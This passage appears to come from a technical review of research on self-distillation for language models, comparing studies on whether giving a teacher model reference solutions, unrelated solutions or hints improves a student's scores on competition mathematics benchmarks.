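If students improve because the teacher knows the answer, giving the teacher a solution to a different problem should not help. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* by giving the teacher a worked solution and telling it that the solution was for a different problem. The student saw only its own problem, as usual. The scores below are averages over many attempts at three sets of 30 competition problems, two from different years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and one from a Harvard-MIT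 tournament (HMMT).

| What the Qwen3-4B teacher saw | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Solution to the student's problem | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| The same algebra example every time | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| That example with an error and a wrong answer | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
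| A worked solution of 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Only the correct final answer | 18.7% | 17.9% | 9.2% |

With Qwen3-8B, solutions to other problems beat the matching solutions by 9 to 11 points on all three sets. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from how a worked mathematical example changes the teacher's predictions. Physics and 1 + 1 gave bad results, so the choice of example still matters. But each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

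Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with five models. When attempts stopped after 256 tokens, the full solution raised the average score by 0.9 points, an unrelated solution lowered it by 0.7, and the correct answer alone lowered it by 3.7. When attempts could run to 1,024 tokens, both kinds of solution lowered the average by 1.0 and the answer alone lowered it by 5.0. But for Qwen3-1.7B at the longer limit, an unrelated solution raised the score by 2.8 points, more than the full solution (1.3) or the answer alone (1.1). In another test on this model, wrong answers gave slightly higher scores than correct ones.

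Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found more value in the right solution. They prepared six references for each problem, ranging from the answer alone to the complete reasoning, and also included a teacher with no reference. The table shows the gain in accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B after 100 steps.

| Reference | Gain in percentage points |
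|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
| Correct answer | 2.4 |
| Narrative summary | 2.5 |
| Ordered key steps | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 |
| Complete reasoning | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared without any reference. The polished solution added 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the six references tested. In single runs, replacing the polished solution or the key steps with those of another problem lowered accuracy by about 2 points. With a different model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 training steps, but by step 100 all the SmolLM3-3B students had fallen below the untrained model.

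### What a teacher without a reference can add

A frozen copy of the student given the same input should start with the same predictions, so the student would have nothing to learn from it. Zhang and colleagues made the teacher differ from the student by using two modes of Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering, in *thinking mode*, or answer directly. The student wrote its attempts directly, and the teacher scored them in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues then tested the student's long reasoning, which this training can also improve because both modes use the same weights.

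Qwen3 scores much higher with thinking on. In Li and colleagues' tests on four competitions, the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models averaged 53.5% with thinking on and 15.8% with it off. When a thinking teacher scored direct attempts, the students reached 56.2% in thinking mode. They still reached 55.4% without a reference.

Ichihara and colleagues avoided this complication with their 4B and 8B models by turning thinking off for both roles. The right solution still raised the average over the three competitions from 18.7% to 23.1% for the 4B model and from 20.4% to 31.1% for the 8B model. When Li and colleagues turned thinking off for both roles, the average over their three Qwen3 models fell slightly, from 15.8% to 15.2%. The difference in modes cannot explain why the two studies' results conflict.

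Zhang and colleagues also found that, with the same references, students that trained on short, direct attempts improved, while students that trained on long attempts in thinking mode got worse. The second group also received feedback on a smaller part of each attempt, so thinking mode may not be the only reason it got worse. Robert and Qader report a related result from Kaur and colleagues, in which privileged information lowered the scores of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned models.

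### Towards the teacher or away from it?

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving the teacher the solution mainly changes how long the student reasons. A teacher that knows the answer has less need to explore, so it assigns lower probability to words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to match such a teacher exactly, its average response shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

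The usual version of the method does not match the teacher exactly. To keep training stable, it caps what each token can add to the loss, and He and colleagues show that the cap can reverse the direction of training. In the equation example, the term for 11 is 0.93 · ln(0.93 / 0.125), or about 1.9, far above the usual cap of 0.05. The capped term no longer pulls the student towards 11, but the terms for the other candidates still pull the student towards them. By He and colleagues' formula, the student's effective target for 11 becomes

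0.93 × 12.5% = 11.6%

This is slightly below the starting 12.5%. He and colleagues used a cap of 0.0000001, which affects almost every token that the teacher prefers. Their students moved away from the teacher, wrote more and became more accurate. With the usual cap, smaller disagreements still pull the student towards the teacher, so this experiment doesn't show that every version of the method pushes the student away.

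They then made the reversal explicit with *Teacher Reversal Alignment*, which trains the student towards a distribution r given by

r(v) ∝ p(v)^(n+1) / q(v)^n

where n sets the strength. In the example with n = 1, the target for 11 is about 0.2%, so the student learns to avoid the correct candidate. Even so, the best models trained in this way improved from 14.4% to 41.0% on AIME 2024 at 1.7B, from 23.1% to 67.1% at 4B, and from 27.1% to 73.8% at 8B. Solutions to unrelated problems gave nearly the same gains. With n = 1, the responses kept growing until every one hit the limit of 32,000 tokens, and accuracy dropped to zero.

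This is strong evidence that a solution can change a student's accuracy without the student learning the solution's content. But He and colleagues kept thinking mode off throughout, and the models already reason at length when it is on. Reversal may therefore mostly restore an ability that was disabled by turning the mode off, so the gains might not carry over to models that lack it.

The evidence is also mixed on whether discouraging words like "wait" causes the harm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher discouraged such words in both the set-up where students improved and the one where they got worse. Removing the loss at these words hardly changed how often students used them.

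Average accuracy can also rise while the student loses some of its range. Robert and Qader cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The drop is consistent with a teacher that favours one method over others that also work.

### Teachers that hold something back

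*Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) proposes a constrained teacher that sees hidden information about a task, reads the student's attempts and writes improved reasoning and actions for the student to train on. The teacher may use the hidden information only as far as the student could follow. For instance, if it knows that a key is in a certain drawer, it can suggest searching the drawers first, but it shouldn't tell the student to open that drawer as if the student knew where the key was. On text games, online shopping and command-line tasks, this training let a Llama 3 student with 8 billion parameters outperform GPT-4o, a stronger model that served as a teacher. According to the paper's analysis, success depends on balancing the teacher's extra information against what the student can reproduce.

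The β term in π-Distill sets a similar limit during training by penalising the teacher for acting unlike the student. Penaloza and colleagues found this penalty crucial for stable training whenever they trained the teacher. But a teacher can also become too similar to the student. When the hint contained only tool names and training used only the teacher's objective, the teacher and student became nearly identical on retail tasks. The teacher had learned to ignore the hint, and the result was worse than plain reinforcement learning.

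Zhang's remedy for shortcuts uses two teachers. One reads only the first half of the solution, without the answer, and the other reads all of it. The student trains towards a mixture:

log q_mix = log q_half + λ · (log q_full − log q_half) + constant

With λ = 0 the student follows the first teacher, and with λ = 1 the second. If the half-informed teacher in the equation example gives every candidate 12.5%, the mixture with λ = 0.6 gives 11 a probability of about 68%, compared with 93% from the fully informed teacher. The unsupported step is therefore still the most likely candidate.

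The experiments showed a similar partial improvement. The final model took 18 shortcuts, compared with 23 for a student of the fully informed teacher. It scored 70.3 on average, compared with 67.9 for that student and 65.2 for a student of the half-informed teacher. The full solution therefore contained useful guidance that the first half lacked. Zhang tested only one model.

Another option is to rewrite the solution as a hint. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the full solution with the name of a useful method, a general way to frame the problem, the problem's category, and the answer alone. The table shows the average of each student's best scores on three competitions.

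| Teacher's reference | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The hints had a small advantage, and only with the two larger models. For the framing and the category, the advantage held up on average over three training runs. For those two models, the answer alone did about as well as the full solution, whereas Li and colleagues found the answer alone harmful. Tian and colleagues used a teacher in thinking mode and attempts in direct mode, so some of the gain in every row may come from that difference.

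Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe when the student could reconstruct it at test time, and they rank the final answer as the riskiest kind. Tian and colleagues' results don't fit that ranking well, though the small gains from hints are consistent with their general proposal.

Even a more capable teacher can teach less effectively when it is given the solution. He et al. used a newer 4B Qwen model to teach Qwen3-1.7B. The student averaged 53.6% over seven tests when the teacher was given only the problems, and 51.2% when the teacher was also given the solutions. The student's responses were shorter in the second case.

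Feedback on the student's own attempt may be easier to follow than a complete solution. Robert and Qader describe a method by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copies the correct steps of an attempt word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. A teacher given this critique changes its predictions mainly where the student went wrong, while a teacher given a reference solution changes them throughout. Scores were 5.3 points higher with the critique than with the reference solution, but the method requires a critic that can find the error.
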